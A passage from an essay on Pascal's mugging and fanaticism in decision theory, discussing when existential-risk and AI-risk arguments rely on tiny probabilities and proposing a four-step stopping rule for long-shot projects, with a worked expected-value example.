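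According to the EA Forum, people don't usually regard the case for voting as a mugging, even though one vote is so unlikely to matter. Similarly, if a seatbelt saves a driver's life on one trip in five million, wearing it on 50,000 trips has about a 1% chance of doing so. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts a comparison of this kind by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, but denies that it justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge prize. Buckling up on each trip helps reduce a substantial overall risk, but the chances from paying muggers wouldn't add up in the same way, as the calculation with eight billion people showed.

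### Which existential-risk arguments are muggings

Some arguments about existential risk do have the mugging's structure. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a stranger in a pub who tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will save humanity. He explains that the brewery also makes vaccines and needs £2 for its electricity bill before a secret group releases a plague. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. But humanity's future could contain ten quadrillion people, so the pint would save ten lives on average.

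Pascal replies that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway. That only cuts the value to a tenth of a life, which is still well worth a pint. The stranger then warns him that every choice is now a mugging. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat on the way to prevent a nuclear war, while another shop's bright orange packaging might make a future leader rash. These possible effects need not cancel out exactly, and the smallest difference between them would outweigh everything else Pascal cares about. But he has no evidence about which way the difference goes.

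The ordinary case for reducing AI risk doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose 10,000 people could together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each would cut it by one in a million on average, which in a population of eight billion saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations. As with voting, each person's share is small but the group's effect is substantial. Critics can still object that the one percentage point is a guess, or that the work might make things worse. These are serious objections, but they concern the evidence and are separate from the mugging objection.

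The argument doesn't become a Pascal's mugging even under great pessimism. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, the figure used earlier to illustrate Yudkowsky's view, doubling it would save eight million lives on average. But log odds can make it hard to see when the chance has become too small. A commenter on Ladish's post found 32 units of trouble easier to think about than a decimal with some 30 zeros. Thirty-two units means a chance of about one in 4.3 billion if the units are bits, or one in 10^32 if they are powers of ten. Doubling even the larger of these chances would save only about two of the people now alive on average. At Wilkinson's illustrative figure of $2,000 to prevent a death from malaria, a donor could save as many lives for less than $4,000.

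Arguments that rely on the far future fall between the examples of the pub and the polling station. If a project adds only one in a trillion to humanity's chance of survival, its value depends almost entirely on humanity having an immense future. As Thorstad shows, such a future is likely only if the danger soon falls. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring very small chances doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most. This claim is easiest to accept when people acting together have a substantial chance of affecting the far future.

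### A stopping rule

None of the ways out is free of problems, but people still have to decide when to stop. A workable rule for a project has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the next stage of work would add to the chance of winning, leaving out what has already been spent. Correct the estimate for how often similar ones have proved right.
2. Ask what evidence would look different if the chance were ten times lower. If there is none, and the whole effort has less than about one chance in a million, pay only for a search for evidence.
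3. Otherwise, multiply the gain by the value of winning, and compare the result with the best other use of the same effort.
4. If the other use is better, look for a cheap test that could change the answer. If there is no such test, stop, and write down what would justify starting again.

Suppose a team could use next year's budget to save 150 lives for certain, or continue a project that would save a million people if it succeeded. There is a 10% chance that another year's work would add 0.1 percentage points to the project's chance of success, and a 90% chance that it would add nothing. A short trial would show which is true, but it would use money that could otherwise save 20 lives.

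| Choice | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| Continue without a trial | 100 |
| Stop now | 150 |
| Run the trial, then decide | 215 |

If the trial is impossible, the team should stop. In the 10% of cases where the project was sound, stopping loses 850 expected lives, because the team gives up 1,000 to save 150. Continuing with a worthless project would lose only 150, but that mistake is nine times as likely.

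The second step has a drawback too, because people may first hear of a real danger as a claim without evidence. If a group really had a one-in-two-million chance of saving eight billion people but couldn't support the figure, the rule would lead it to give up 4,000 expected lives. The cut-off is arbitrary, but at that level people can't tell by judgement whether a chance is one in a million or one in a trillion.

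The rule doesn't solve Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, since the devil's tickets come with exact and reliable probabilities. Someone who followed the rule and put no ceiling on the value of extra years would accept every trade and die that night. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people can refuse the trades without being irrational, because formal decision theory is only a tool and breaks when the values are huge. His view seems reasonable for a bargain with the devil, but people could also use it to dismiss any calculation whose answer they disliked.
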